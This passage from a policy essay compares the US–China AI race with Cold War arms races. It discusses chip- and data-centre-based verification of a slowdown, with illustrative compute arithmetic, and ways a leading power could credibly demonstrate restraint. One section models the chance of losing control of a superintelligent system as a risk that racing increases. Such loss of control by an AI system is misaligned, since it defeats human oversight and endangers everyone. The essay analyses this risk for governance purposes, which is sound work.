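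Progress in AI is partly public. American analysts in 1959 could not test a Soviet missile, but anyone can try a Chinese model once its developer releases it. A complete surprise like Biopreparat is also less likely while companies advertise their results. The record of imaginary rivals is therefore a less reliable guide to how good Chinese models are, though it is still relevant to unreleased systems and the government's intentions. AI capability is also hard to measure. Missiles were easy to count once a satellite had found them, but Axios noted in 2025 that experts could not say with confidence which of two models was smarter.

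A short lag matters more in AI than it did with the hydrogen bomb, which helps the case for racing. York could tolerate being a few months behind on the bomb because stockpiles grow slowly, but a developer can copy a finished AI system as soon as it has enough computers to run it. If AI also speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America should build a large lead partly so that it could use some of it for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would neither attack first nor refuse American terms, and that Washington would choose to use the lead that way.

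The last difference counts against racing. The owner of a nuclear bomb can normally decide whether it goes off, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a superintelligent system. Suppose that losing control would be exactly as bad as China getting there first, and ignore the cost of building. Let *p* be the chance that China builds it if America holds back, and *a* the chance that America loses control of its own. Building first then reduces the expected loss only if

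*p* > *a*.

Haste raises *a* because it leaves less time for safety work. This undermines the lesson, persuasive in 1942, that a small chance of a terrible rival can justify rushing. The refugee physicists could treat an Allied bomb as protection against a German one, but a second superintelligence would not necessarily protect anyone from the first.

### What inspectors could count

An agreement to slow down would probably start with hardware. Many proposals treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, because developers need them in large numbers and few factories can make them.

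| What to check | How | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | factory output, sales records, inspections | smuggled chips, secret production, computers rented abroad |
| Large data centres | satellite photographs, electricity supply | what the computers are doing |
| Large training runs | inspectors, or devices that record how chips are used | runs split between sites or disguised as ordinary work |
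| Algorithms and copied models | hardly anything short of spying | nearly everything |

The largest training runs are the easiest to find because they need so much power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Each chip completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so a run of that length needs roughly 290,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, the site uses more than 430 megawatts, about the output of a moderate-sized power station, and would be very hard to hide.

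If better algorithms cut the computing required to a third each year, then after three years the same result would need about 11,000 chips and 16 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres could supply. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run developers could build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. An agreement based on counting chips might therefore delay superintelligence, but its limits would have to become stricter every year.

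Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the normal economy, and verification has worked under those conditions before. Vaynman and Volpe's work on dual-use technology points to a difficulty, which is that the same chips can train a dangerous model and answer customers' questions on the same day. An isolated, state-run project would fit Katzke and Futerman's description, but today's leading companies use the same kind of equipment to train models and serve customers.

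The missile gap is a useful precedent because large data centres, like missile bases, take time to build, and satellites can photograph both. Even without an agreement, counting data centres could show whether China was preparing a sprint, though not whether a research team had found a method that needs much less computing power.

### Showing restraint

A country that expects to win can also try to make its rival less afraid. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This promise concerns using AI, not building it. Patell and Guest see two main problems with it. An aggressive government might behave well until it had the advantage, because the gains from breaking the promise could then be enormous. Governments also change, and a sincere president cannot bind a successor.

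A leader can "tie his hands" by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. In this case the embarrassment probably would not outweigh the advantage of dominating the world. Patell and Guest think technical guarantees that remove the option would be stronger, but several of their ideas depend on technology that does not exist.

The task is easier if the rival is uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that America would be that country, and an 80 percent chance that America would then use the advantage against them. Multiplied together, these give a 20 percent chance of disaster. A believable promise that cut the last figure to 40 percent would cut the chance of disaster to 10 percent, which might be enough to prevent a desperate response.

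American companies cannot easily make such promises separately from their government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A Chinese official who reads a company's appeal for restraint next to its request for tighter chip controls may reasonably take both as American policy.
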